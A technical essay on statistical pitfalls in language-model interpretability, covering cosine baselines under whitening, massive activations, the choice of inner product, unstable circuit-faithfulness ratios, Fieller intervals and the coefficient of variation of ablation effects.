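Gemma-2B has 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, so its tokens can't all be perpendicular. But random vectors in high dimensions nearly are. If they are spread evenly, their participation ratio is $n$, so their typical cosine, as for noise, is

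$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2{,}048}} \approx 0.022$$

The critics concluded that a cosine near zero is only notable if it is clearly smaller than this.

Whitening guarantees a similar figure even when the vectors aren't random. If the $k$ whitened vectors have equal lengths and $k$ exceeds $n$, the mean squared cosine over all pairs is

$$\frac{k/n - 1}{k - 1}$$

For Gemma-2B, the square root of this is again 0.022. Whitening therefore fixes the overall level of similarity between tokens in advance, and only the pattern of which tokens are similar can provide information about language.

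Simplices are just as easy to get. Three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line, and four form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane. Random points in 2,048 dimensions practically never do either. The nonsense words also gathered at the corners, because the plots showed the same words that the code had used to estimate the vectors. A direction that gives 100 words the same score has to satisfy 100 equations in 2,048 coefficients, so one nearly always exists. The size of the simplex may still be informative. In another replication, with tokens drawn at random from Gemma's vocabulary, the random categories also formed simplices but lay closer to the centre than the animal categories did.

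### Controls that separate meaning from set inclusion

In a reply on the online forum LessWrong, Park pointed out that the critics had never estimated a vector for joy. They had plotted joy words in the plane of "sadness" and "all emotions", but that plane can't show the angle between joy and sadness. Park estimated the cosine between joy and sadness at 0.22, ten times the typical random value, so the two vectors are neither opposite nor perpendicular. The cosine between sadness and sadness minus joy was 0.68, whereas the critics had implied in a caption that it was zero.

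Park agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines, and Park and colleagues added several to the final paper, published at ICLR 2025. They first replaced each parent with a random concept, and the cosine moved far from zero, as the geometry predicts. If child and parent are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between $\ell_{\text{child}} - \ell_{\text{parent}}$ and $\ell_{\text{parent}}$ is $-1/\sqrt{2} \approx -0.71$. The critics' $1/\sqrt{n}$ baseline therefore doesn't apply to this relation unless the child's words also belong to the parent.

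Next, they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the tokens, which destroys meaning but keeps each child's words inside its parent's set. The cosines stayed near zero, so set inclusion alone was enough to produce the result, as in the spoon example. The critics were right that a meaningless hierarchy passes the original test.

To break the inclusion, Park and colleagues estimated each concept from its own random 70% of the words. The real concepts stayed near zero, while the shuffled ones moved to about −0.2. To see why, let the parent have $N$ words whose vectors are unrelated and have squared length $L$. The expected dot product of parent and child is still $L/N$, but averaging fewer words raises the parent's squared length to $L/(0.7N)$. Subtracting the squared length from the dot product now gives $-0.43\,L/N$ instead of zero. The cosine is −0.24 if the parent has twice as many words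 as the child, and −0.19 if it has three times as many. Real concepts don't shift this way because their words share a common component, which both samples capture.

The split test is therefore good evidence that words in a category resemble one another, but weaker evidence for right angles. If a parent's vector is the average of its words, the differences between the parent and its children cancel out when weighted by their numbers of words. Their dot products with the parent must average zero for any data, so the evidence lies in how tightly the individual values cluster around zero. (Park and colleagues used a variant of linear discriminant analysis, for which this holds only approximately.)

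Their test on held-out words is more direct. They estimated each concept from 70% of its words and scored the other 30%, on a scale where members should score 1 and other words 0. Held-out members scored close to 1 with the real vectors and close to 0 with shuffled ones. A direction that merely solves 100 equations for 100 words would fail this test. Sibling concepts such as mammal and bird also had similar vectors, but not after shuffling.

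The steering results are less precise than the theory. Adding the direction from "plant" to "animal" changed the logit differences between plant and animal words by 5.1 on average, and those between mammal and reptile words by only −0.06. But the second change had a standard deviation of 1.2, so many individual pairs moved by more than a logit. On simplices, Park argued that the real contribution was to define concept vectors with a magnitude. This definition implies that words should gather at a simplex's corners, but in practice they are somewhat dispersed around them.

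### What later studies add

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, offer a simpler explanation for the pattern. They assumed only that words closer together in WordNet occur near each other more often in text, and that this association falls exponentially with WordNet distance. Word vectors built from this assumption closely matched the right angles in Gemma-2B's, though the angles were not exactly 90 degrees even without noise. The hierarchy in the vectors can therefore be real even if the model has no special mechanism for hierarchies.

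Their model also predicts that, in a small tree of organisms, the second principal direction separates plants from animals, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. Gemma's vectors matched this coarse-to-fine order much better than shuffled vectors did.

All of this concerns the final layer and single-token words. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) looked for hierarchies in intermediate layers and then intervened on them. For example, they subtracted a "part of France" direction from the activations for "Paris", added a "part of Germany" direction, and checked whether Germany became the more probable answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, these edits succeeded in 67% of cases for locations and 35% for research topics. The edits show that the directions influence predictions, but they don't test whether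 the directions are perpendicular.

### A few coordinates that control the cosine

Without whitening, analysts have the opposite problem, because one large coordinate can outweigh all the others. Suppose two vectors have the same value $M$ in one coordinate, while their remaining coordinates have length $r$ and a cosine of $c$. Their overall cosine is

$$\frac{M^2 + r^2 c}{M^2 + r^2}$$

Two vectors that share a coordinate of $M = 100$ have a cosine of 0.98 even if their remaining coordinates, with norm $r = 10$, are exactly opposed. A shared mean has the same effect because it is also a large common component.

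Language models do produce such vectors. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) studied massive activations, which are extreme values in a few coordinates of a few tokens. These tokens are mostly the first token in the text and delimiters such as full stops. In Llama 2 7B, 31,887 of the 32,000 vocabulary items developed massive activations when placed first. The ratios between the extreme values are nearly fixed, so the vectors of different tokens with massive activations have cosine similarities close to 1.

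Here the similarity is a property of the computation. Before each layer, the model applies its own normalisation:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

In a model with $d = 4{,}096$, normalisation turns two activations whose only non-zero coordinates are (1000, 5) and (1000, −5) into about (64, 0.32) and (64, −0.32). Their cosine similarity is unchanged, but the distance between them shrinks from 10 to 0.64. The next layer receives almost the same input from both tokens, so it is correct to call them nearly identical at this point. The differences may still matter later, because each layer adds to the activations without erasing them, and layers near the end cancel the extreme values.

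Sun and colleagues also trained models with other forms of normalisation. Replacing RMSNorm with a bounded function that acts on each coordinate separately cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 153 while barely changing how well the model predicted text. The spikes result from the model's design and aren't necessary for good predictions.

Massive activations can still cause an artefact of the analysis when the data are centred. Suppose one token in 100 has a value of 1,000 in some coordinate and the other 99 have zero. The mean is 10, so centring gives every ordinary token a value of −10 there. If the ordinary tokens' vectors were perpendicular and had length 10 before centring, the cosine between any two of them rises from 0 to about 0.5. Calculating the mean without the first token and the delimiters avoids this.

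Dominant directions also affect comparisons of weights. The composition score, a common measure of how strongly one attention head feeds into another, gives more weight to the directions that the heads' matrices stretch most. Yamagiwa and colleagues replace it with the projection kernel, which measures only how far two heads' subspaces overlap:

$$\mathrm{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos^2\theta_i$$

The $\theta_i$ are the angles between the best-matched directions of the two $m$-dimensional subspaces. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlations between the two measures were 0.84 to 0.89 over all pairs of heads, but −0.25 to 0.19 among pairs in the top 3% on either measure. Selecting pairs that score high on either measure lowers the correlation by itself, but an analyst who looks only at the strongest connections will still get a different set from each measure.

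Like whitening, the projection kernel weights all of a head's directions equally, including those the head barely uses. Its baseline is also above zero, since two random 64-dimensional subspaces of GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional space have an expected score of $64^2/768 \approx 5.3$. Yamagiwa and colleagues justify the kernel by showing that its strongest connections concentrate among heads that earlier experiments had linked to the indirect-object task, and that they do so more clearly than the composition score's strongest connections.

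### Choosing an inner product

The angle between two vectors $a$ and $b$ depends on the inner product $a^\top M b$, so a claim about angles should specify $M$. Ordinary cosines use the identity matrix, and whitening uses the inverse covariance. The choice can decide the result, as it did when Park and colleagues centred Gemma's unembedding vectors without whitening them and the right angles seen with whitening disappeared.

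That doesn't refute their claim, because the logits don't determine the ordinary angles between unembedding vectors. Multiplying every unembedding vector by an invertible matrix $A$ and every final activation by $A^{-\top}$ leaves all the logits unchanged but can change the angles. The whitened inner product is the same in every such version of the model.

It also has a direct meaning for the output. If $\delta_a$ and $\delta_b$ are two changes to the final activation, the matching inner product is

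$$\delta_a^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)\,\delta_b = \frac{1}{k}\sum_y \tilde\Delta_a(y)\,\tilde\Delta_b(y)$$

where $\tilde\Delta$ is the change in each logit minus the average change. Two steering directions are perpendicular in Park and colleagues' sense exactly when their centred effects on the logits are perpendicular.

But this inner product, like Euclidean length, weights all 256,000 tokens equally, however improbable they are. A reasonable alternative weights each token by its probability $p(y)$, both in the sum and in the average it subtracts. For small changes, half an effect's squared length under the weighted inner product approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions.

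The cosine similarity between two ablations' effects on the logits can change sign depending on whether tokens are weighted equally or by probability. Suppose "cup" and "glass" each have a probability of almost 0.5, and two other tokens have almost none. One ablation changes the four logits by (1, −1, 3, −3) and another by (1, −1, −3, 3). Weighting tokens equally gives a cosine of −0.8, so the ablations look nearly opposite. Weighting by probability gives a cosine of almost 1, because both ablations shift the prediction from "glass" to "cup" by the same amount.

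Choosing an inner product is harder for intermediate layers. Park and colleagues leave this question open because their whitening applies only to the final layer. Analysts can at least repeat the comparison under a second, equally defensible inner product. Nava and Wyart did this for their coarse-to-fine pattern, which appeared both with and without whitening.

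## Ratios that become unstable when the reference effect is small

In the first toy example, dividing all three effects by the same reference effect kept their proportions. But circuit studies often use a separate reference effect for each prompt. If the model's output barely changes on some prompt, the denominator is close to zero, and the ratio can take almost any value.

### The recovered fraction and faithfulness

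To score an activation patch, researchers compare three runs: a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", a corrupted one, "The Colosseum is in", and the corrupted prompt with one component's activation patched in from the clean run. Let $L$ be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, measure how much of the clean behaviour returns:

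$$\text{recovered fraction} = \frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{corrupted}}}{L_{\text{clean}} - L_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If $L$ is −3 in the corrupted run, 3 in the clean run and 0 in the patched run, patching the component recovers half of the effect.

Faithfulness applies the same idea to a whole circuit. The analyst ablates everything outside the circuit $C$ and compares the result with the full model $N$. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define it as

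$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is a logit difference and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component ablated. They considered using the plain difference between circuit and model, but preferred a ratio because it gives 0 and 1 a fixed meaning. At 0 the circuit does no better than the fully ablated model, and at 1 it matches the full model.

Both ratios can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that some components work against the correct answer, so a circuit that leaves them out can appear to recover more than the full performance. Suppose the helpful components add 5 to the logit difference and the opposing ones subtract 2, for a full effect of 3. A circuit that keeps 60% of the helpful effect and leaves out the opposing components also has an effect of 3, so it scores 1.

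### Equal errors, very different ratios

Suppose an analyst tests one circuit on two prompts.

| | Full effect | Circuit effect | Absolute error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 4.0 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Prompt B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 5.0 |

The circuit falls short by 0.4 logits on Prompt A and overshoots by 0.4 on Prompt B. The mean ratio is 2.95, which suggests that the circuit triples the model's behaviour, although it doesn't do so on either prompt. The two errors cancel in the ratio of the means, which is $4.1/4.1 = 1.0$ and suggests a perfect circuit.

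Collecting more prompts does not necessarily stabilise the average size of the ratio. If the full effects are spread smoothly through zero, effects smaller than 0.01 in magnitude are about ten times rarer than effects smaller than 0.1, but with the same absolute error their ratios are ten times larger. Each tenfold step towards zero therefore adds about as much to the average as the step before, so the average does not converge.

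### Scores of tens of thousands of percent

In 2023, Wang and colleagues used such a ratio to evaluate one of the best-known circuits in the field, which identifies the indirect object of a sentence in GPT-2 small. For example, given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the correct answer is "Mary". They reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference between the two names.

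Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the circuit and found that a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. The score is the circuit's logit difference divided by the full model's, with no baseline subtracted, so a difference of 2 in the circuit and 0.01 in the full model would give 20,000%. They also got substantially higher scores when they calculated the ratio for each prompt and then averaged the ratios, instead of averaging the logit differences before dividing, as Wang and colleagues had done.

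The scores also depended on what was ablated and where. Wang and colleagues ablated whole components outside the circuit. When Miller and colleagues ablated individual connections instead, the scores rose, and the median was well above 100% in the version that best matched the original hypothesis. Ablating at every token position, including those the circuit specifies, lowered the scores. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) lists eight choices that define an analysis of this kind, including the ablation, the metric and the size of the circuit.

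A small compiled transformer shows why there may be no correct ablation. It calculates the proportion of characters so far that are "x", and one of its connections carries only the token positions. Setting that connection to zero removes the positions, so the circuit must include it. Replacing its value with the one from another input changes nothing, because the positions are the same in every input, so the circuit can leave it out. Whether the connection belongs in the circuit depends on whether tracking positions counts as part of the task.

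Miller and colleagues attributed the spread in scores between prompts to a fault in the indirect-object circuit, which matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts. A few tiny denominators could explain the extreme scores, but they are less likely to explain the interquartile range, which was as wide as 50 percentage points, because outliers hardly affect the middle half of the data.

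### Where extreme scores come from

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that the variation between prompts is largely benign. They studied GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M on three tasks: subject–verb agreement, identifying the indirect object, and choosing a year later than a given one. They write $Q$ for the change in the output metric between the corrupted and the clean prompt, and define

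$$U = \left|1 - \frac{Q_{\text{circuit}}}{Q_{\text{full}}}\right|$$

as the circuit's unfaithfulness, with 0 the best score.

$U$ still varied enormously when Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each prompt, so the variation was not solely due to circuits chosen for average performance fitting some prompts badly. In one agreement template on GPT-2 small, with circuits of about 826 connections, most prompts had low scores but one reached 20. The same prompt scored 0.27 with 31 connections and about 80 at another size. A small circuit can match the model on a single prompt by coincidence and then stop matching it as more connections are added.

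The metric for this task is the probability of the correct verb forms minus that of the incorrect ones, so it lies between −1 and 1 and the circuit can miss by at most 2. A score of 80 therefore requires a full effect of at most $2/80 = 0.025$. The model hardly responded to the change from a singular to a plural subject. The score is large because it divides the circuit's error by that small response.

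Across templates and circuit sizes, extreme scores mostly occurred where $|Q_{\text{full}}|$ was near zero. This negative correlation is weak evidence by itself, because dividing any error by $|Q_{\text{full}}|$ tends to create one, as with Pearson's ratios. The undivided gap, $|Q_{\text{circuit}} - Q_{\text{full}}|$, is more informative. It generally rose with $|Q_{\text{full}}|$, so the prompts with the worst scores tended to have small absolute errors. Exceptions included the year task, where the gap first rose and then fell. Wu and colleagues left out the top 30% of each template's range of effect sizes to allow for this.

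They explain the pattern by what they call selective contribution scaling, in which the most important connections contribute much more when the behaviour is stronger, while the minor ones contribute about the same. They score each connection by its contribution to the output, and the contributions of any set of connections that together carry the whole signal add up to $Q_{\text{full}}$. In an invented example, the top connections contribute 3.8 on one prompt and the rest contribute 0.2. On a weaker prompt, the top connections contribute 0.1 and the rest 0.15. A circuit made of only the top connections misses 5% of the first effect and 60% of the second, although the absolute error falls from 0.2 to 0.15.

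Scores as high as 20 also require contributions that nearly cancel. If the circuit contributes 0.21 and everything else contributes −0.20, the full effect is 0.01 and $U$ is 20, although the circuit's contribution differs from the full effect by only 0.2.

Wu and colleagues are right that such a score does not indicate a catastrophic failure, but "benign" goes a little too far for the 60% case. Most of what the model does on that prompt happens outside the circuit, so a researcher who wants to explain that particular prompt has the wrong explanation. The error is unimportant only if the question is about the task as a whole.

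For whole datasets, they recommend the ratio of sums, which is the same as weighting each prompt's ratio by its full effect:

$$\frac{\sum_n Q_{\text{circuit},n}}{\sum_n Q_{\text{full},n}} = \sum_n w_n\,\frac{Q_{\text{circuit},n}}{Q_{\text{full},n}}, \qquad w_n = \frac{Q_{\text{full},n}}{\sum_k Q_{\text{full},k}}$$

Prompt B would get a weight of only 2.4%. This prevents extreme values but also gives the misleading 1.0 above, because errors in opposite directions still cancel.

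### What later benchmarks changed

Mueller and colleagues removed some of the freedom that Miller and colleagues had criticised. Their benchmark fixes the corrupted version of every prompt and measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model to all of it. It also splits faithfulness into two scores, where $k$ is the share of the model's connections in the circuit:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

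The first, the circuit performance ratio, is higher for circuits that perform better, even if they outperform the full model. The second, the circuit-model distance, counts a departure from the full model's performance in either direction as an error. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) adopts both, and suggests using the distance to explain everything the model does, including unwanted behaviour. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out that a method that correctly finds strong opposing components will include them early, which lowers $f$ and worsens the distance.

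Both scores still divide by the full effect. The benchmark mostly avoids small denominators by using tasks that the models can do. For example, GPT-2 small gets 92% right on the indirect-object task but 6% on the multiple-choice questions, and the benchmark reports its circuit-model distance only for the indirect-object task.

Explaining a model's answer to one ordinary question offers no such protection. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2025) looked for the circuits behind Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's answers to individual marketing questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Their metric is the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the three wrong ones.

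| Question | Full model, original | Full model, corrupted | Circuit | Ratio | Bounded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0.00 |

The denominator of the first ratio is a reference effect of just 0.12. On the second question, the model did better on the corrupted version, so the denominator is negative and a circuit gets a higher ratio by performing worse.

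The last column is the replacement that Wu and Barez propose, normalised deviation faithfulness:

$$\text{NDF} = 1 - \min\left(\left|\frac{L_{\text{full}} - L_{\text{circuit}}}{L_{\text{full}} - L_{\text{corrupted}}}\right|,\, 1\right)$$

With the cap, a score of 0 means that the circuit's output is at least as far from the full model's as the corrupted run's is. This is sensible, because how much further hardly matters. But the capped score doesn't show the size of the error. Questions 1 and 3 both score 0, although the circuit's error is 0.14 on one and 1.09 on the other.

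Some evidence suggests that the bounded score measures something useful. Wu and Barez built ten circuits for each of 32 prompts on which GPT-2 small showed a strong gender bias. Switching off gender-related features in the highest-scoring circuit reduced the bias by 0.81 logits on average, compared with 0.23 for the lowest-scoring one.

A bounded or well-behaved score can still rank the wrong circuit higher. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of equal size from the same discovery method and finds pairs in which the more faithful circuit does worse on new prompts. In one set of such pairs, choosing the more faithful circuit lowered performance by an average of 11.75 percentage points.

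### Logits, probabilities and divergence

Whether a reference effect is small depends partly on the metric. Suppose only two tokens are possible and an intervention raises the logit difference between them by 0.1.

| Starting logit difference | Change in logit difference | Change in probability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 2.5 percentage points | 0.00125 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.02 percentage points | 0.000012 |

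The same change in logits changes probability, or Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, about a hundred times less when the model is already confident. A ratio of probabilities can therefore be unstable on a prompt where the ratio of logit differences is stable.

Probability also has a floor at zero, which can hide harmful components. In Zhang and Nanda's experiments on the indirect-object task, the correct name had an average probability of 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than that. They counted a component as detected if its effect was two standard deviations from the mean, so a negative effect had to reach −0.027. One attention head known to oppose the correct answer scored −0.022, so they missed it using probability, but they detected it using logit difference. With a stronger corruption, the starting probability was 0.0005, and they missed both of the known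 opposing heads using probability.

Heimersheim and Nanda note that patches can look like a partial recovery in logit difference when they only damage the model. If the corrupted run favours the wrong answer by 3 logits and the clean run favours the right one by 3, a patch that leaves the model with no preference between the two gets a recovered fraction of 0.5. Looking at the two logits separately would help reveal the damage.

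KL divergence compares the whole output distribution and penalises departures in both directions. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses it to measure the distance between circuit and model directly, without dividing by a reference effect. But for small changes, KL divergence is proportional to the square of the change in logits, so a patch that restores half of a small logit change removes three quarters of the divergence, which matters when comparing recovered fractions across metrics. KL divergence can also be infinite when probabilities round to exactly zero, which Wu and colleagues found sometimes happened with Pythia-160M, even in 64-bit arithmetic.

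Errors that are not divided by the reference effect have the opposite weakness to ratios, because they can look small merely when the effect is small. On Prompt B, a circuit that did nothing would miss by only 0.1, which looks excellent next to the error of 0.4 on Prompt A. Researchers should therefore report the empty circuit's error alongside the real circuit's.

### The proportion mediated

Statisticians met this problem long before interpretability researchers did. In a medical trial, a drug may prevent strokes partly by lowering blood pressure and partly in other ways. The total effect is the sum of an indirect effect, which passes through blood pressure, and a direct effect. The proportion mediated is

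$$\text{PM} = \frac{\text{indirect effect}}{\text{indirect effect} + \text{direct effect}}$$

If the indirect effect is 0.5 and the direct effect is −0.4, the proportion mediated is 5.0, the same as the ratio for Prompt B. This isn't a proportion in the ordinary sense, because the two effects have opposite signs.

Sampling error makes the instability worse. *A Simulation Study of Mediated Effect Measures* (MacKinnon, Warsi and Dwyer, 1995) is often cited for the advice that the proportion mediated is unstable in samples of fewer than about 500. Sample size matters mainly because it affects how precisely the total effect is estimated. Suppose the indirect effect is known exactly and the estimated total effect is normally distributed. If the true total effect is twice its standard error, the estimated proportion will be more than double the true value in magnitude, sometimes with the wrong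 sign, in about 16% of samples. If the true total effect is five times its standard error, this happens in only 0.6% of samples.

### Fieller's interval

An interval for a ratio should become very wide when the denominator could be zero, but the usual approximation always gives a finite interval centred on the estimated ratio. The statistician Edgar Fieller found a better method, which avoids dividing by the uncertain quantity.

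Let $a$ be the circuit's average effect and $b$ the full model's, with standard errors $s_a$ and $s_b$ and covariance $s_{ab}$. If the true ratio is $\rho$, then $a - \rho b$ has an expected value of zero. The interval contains every $\rho$ for which the observed $a - \rho b$ is compatible with zero:

$$(a - \rho b)^2 \le t^2\left(s_a^2 - 2\rho s_{ab} + \rho^2 s_b^2\right)$$

For a 95% interval in a large sample, $t$ is about 2. Suppose both standard errors are 0.2 and the errors are independent.

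| Circuit effect | Full effect | Estimated ratio | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 4.0 | 0.9 | 0.77 to 1.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 5.0 | below −1.18 or above 0.51 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 3.0 | every number |

In the second row, the circuit's effect is distinguishable from zero but the full model's isn't. The ratio could be a large positive or large negative number, and the data rule out only the values in between. The usual approximation would give −15 to 25, which wrongly includes the values near zero and omits the extreme ones that the data allow. In the third row, the data don't rule out any value of the ratio. The interval is finite only if $|b|$ is greater than $t s_b$, that is, if the full effect is significantly different from zero.

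The covariance can change the interval considerably. The circuit and the model are usually run on the same prompts, so their average effects tend to rise and fall together. With a correlation of 0.9, the first interval narrows to between 0.86 and 0.94.

Fieller's method covers the sampling error in a ratio of means. It offers no protection against errors that cancel between prompts.

### Reporting the ratio

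The simplest remedy is to report the numerator and denominator. A plot of the circuit's effect against the full model's, with one point per prompt, shows both. Prompts where the two effects are equal lie on the diagonal, and Prompt B, which dominates the average ratio, is only one point near the origin.

Ratios outside the expected range should be left as they are. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit analysis, keeps negative ratios instead of raising them to zero, because the sign is informative. Capping ratios at 1.0 would be just as bad, since it would turn Prompt B's 5.0 into a perfect score.

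An analyst who needs a ratio for each prompt can set a minimum reference effect in advance, based on the noise floor. With noise of 0.084 logits, as in Qwen2.5-0.5B in bfloat16, the reference effect must be at least 0.84 logits to keep the typical error in the denominator at or below 10%. Because this minimum excludes some prompts, the report should include the share retained and the absolute errors on the excluded prompts, where the circuit may be producing an effect that the full model doesn't have.

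The right summary depends on the question:

| Question | Summary | Prompts A and B |
|---|---|---|
| How far is the circuit from the model on a typical prompt? | mean absolute error | 0.4 logits |
| How large are the errors relative to the behaviour? | total absolute error divided by total absolute full effect | 0.195 |
| Does the circuit match the model on average? | ratio of means | 1.0 |
| On how many prompts does it work? | share within 20% of the full effect | 1 of 2 |

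A small reference effect can't make the second summary extremely large, and errors in opposite directions can't cancel in it. When accuracy is the measure of interest, a fixed tolerance avoids the division. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) counts a circuit as faithful if its accuracy is at most a chosen amount below the full model's. This rule is easy to interpret, but it can miss changes in the logits that are too small to alter an answer.

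## Reporting magnitudes that vary across contexts

A feature's effect on the output can have the same direction in every context but be a thousand times larger in one than in another. Dividing each effect by its length hides this difference, so analysts have to report the lengths separately, and these are hard to summarise in one number.

### Why strength varies when direction doesn't

Ablating an SAE feature always subtracts a multiple of the same vector, $d_k$, but the multiple $z_k$ changes with the context. The model's final normalisation then divides the result by the length of the whole activation $h$, which depends on everything else the model has computed. For a feature in the last layer, if the removed part is small and nearly perpendicular to $h$, the change in the logits is about

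$$\Delta \approx -\frac{\sqrt{d}\,z_k}{\lVert h\rVert}\,W_U d_k$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $W_U$ includes the normalisation's learned weights. The direction is fixed, but the length is not. A feature active at strength 6 in an activation of length 100 has 12 times the effect of the same feature at strength 1 in an activation of length 200.

Features in earlier layers also pass through later layers, which respond non-linearly. Suppose a later neuron receives an input $x$ and outputs $\max(0, x-1)$, and the ablation always lowers $x$ by 0.5. The neuron's output falls by 0.5 if $x$ was 3, by 0.1 if $x$ was 1.1, and not at all if $x$ was 0.8. If different neurons respond in different contexts, the direction of the effect changes too.

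The same problem arises when researchers add a vector to the activations. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) sets the vector's length as a fraction of the activation's length, because a fixed length could be negligible in one layer and overwhelming in another. This compensates for the normalisation but not for the later layers. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) writes the steered output as the sum of a part that the residual connections carry straight through and a remainder that depends on the steering strength.

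### The coefficient of variation

The usual measure of relative spread is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean:

$$CV = \frac{\mathrm{std}(m)}{\mathrm{mean}(m)}$$

Hoang and colleagues illustrate the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, with four effects that agree in direction but have magnitudes of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 10.0. The mean is 2.515 and the population standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared deviations by $n$, is 4.321, so the coefficient is 1.72. Dividing by $n-1$ instead gives 1.98, so analysts should state which formula they used.

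A coefficient of 1.72 is almost as high as four magnitudes can produce. The population formula can be rewritten as

$$CV^2 = \frac{n\sum_i m_i^2}{\left(\sum_i m_i\right)^2} - 1 \le n-1$$

The inequality holds because the square of a sum of non-negative numbers is at least the sum of their squares. The maximum is therefore $\sqrt{n-1}$, or 1.73 for four contexts, and occurs when only one magnitude is above zero. Near the maximum, the coefficient barely changes with the size of the outlier: replacing 10.0 with 1 gives 1.60, and replacing it with 1,000 gives 1.73.

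A fixed threshold, such as the 1.00 that Hoang and colleagues use to flag unstable magnitudes, therefore means different things at different sample sizes. Suppose all contexts but one have effects of the same length:

| Contexts | Largest possible CV | Relative length of the outlier at CV = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | no finite length is enough |
| 4 | 1.73 | 6.5 |
| 8 | 2.65 | 5.9 |
| 64 | 7.94 | 10.2 |

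Small samples are also likely to miss rare large effects. If a feature has a huge effect in 1% of contexts, a random sample of eight contexts has an 8% chance of including such a context, while a sample of 64 has a 47% chance. The same feature could easily pass the threshold in one study and fail it in another.

The coefficient is easier to interpret as an effective number of contexts, which is the participation ratio applied to magnitudes:

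$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i m_i\right)^2}{\sum_i m_i^2} = \frac{n}{1+CV^2}$$

For the four magnitudes above it is 1.01, so the average describes practically one context. A coefficient of 1 always corresponds to half the contexts.

### Why the ratio fails near the noise floor

A low coefficient doesn't show that a feature is reliable, because high-dimensional noise also has a nearly constant length. With the 1.5% spread calculated earlier, a feature with no effect would have a coefficient of 0.015 and look far more reliable than most real features.

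Correcting the magnitudes for noise creates the opposite problem, because it can bring the mean close to zero. Suppose the corrected magnitudes in 64 contexts have a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.08, which gives an estimated coefficient of variation of 4. The standard error of the mean is 0.01, so the true mean could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to 0.04, and the true coefficient could be 2 or higher. *A series acceleration algorithm for the gamma-Pareto (type I) convolution* describes the same instability in pharmacokinetics, the study of how drugs move through the body. Small samples that happen to have means near zero produce erratically high coefficients, so the paper recommends taking the median of many coefficients instead of their mean.

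The coefficient also depends on the zero-effect filter. In the example above, a noise floor of 0.05 removes every magnitude except 10.0, and the coefficient drops from 1.72 to 0. Similarly, if a feature has effects of equal magnitude in 14 of 64 contexts and no effect in the other 50, its coefficient is 0 over the 14 retained contexts and 1.89 over all 64. Both figures are correct, but readers need to know what share of contexts was retained to interpret either one.

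### Comparing the alternatives

Two features can have the same coefficient for different reasons. In the table, the first feature has effects of length 1 in 63 contexts and 10.2 in one. The second has effects of length 2 in 32 contexts and 0.001 in the other 32.

| Summary | One outlier | Two halves |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of variation | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Median | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Quartile coefficient of dispersion | 0 | 1.00 |
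| Largest context's share of total squared magnitude | 62% | 3% |
| Coefficient of variation without the largest context | 0 | 1.01 |

The median describes the first feature well but the second badly, since no context has an effect near 1. Quartiles distinguish the two. The quartile coefficient of dispersion, as *Data-Driven Discovery of Immune Contexture Biomarkers* defines it, is

$$QCD = \frac{p_{75}-p_{25}}{p_{75}+p_{25}}$$

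where $p_{25}$ and $p_{75}$ are the 25th and 75th percentiles. In a study of leaf measurements, *Quartile coefficient of variation is more robust than CV* found that removing outliers hardly changed the quartile version. That robustness isn't always welcome for ablation effects. A feature that matters in only one context out of 64 may be doing something specific and important there, and the quartiles ignore that context entirely.

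The largest context's share of the total squared magnitude shows whether one context dominates. For the magnitudes 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 10.0, the share is 99.999%, so a magnitude-weighted average would describe almost nothing but the largest context. Repeating the analysis without that context shows how much the results depend on it. Here the mean falls from 2.515 to 0.02 and the coefficient of variation from 1.72 to 0.41. The analyst should examine the excluded context before interpreting it, since it could be a bug, a massive activation or the one input on which the feature performs its function.

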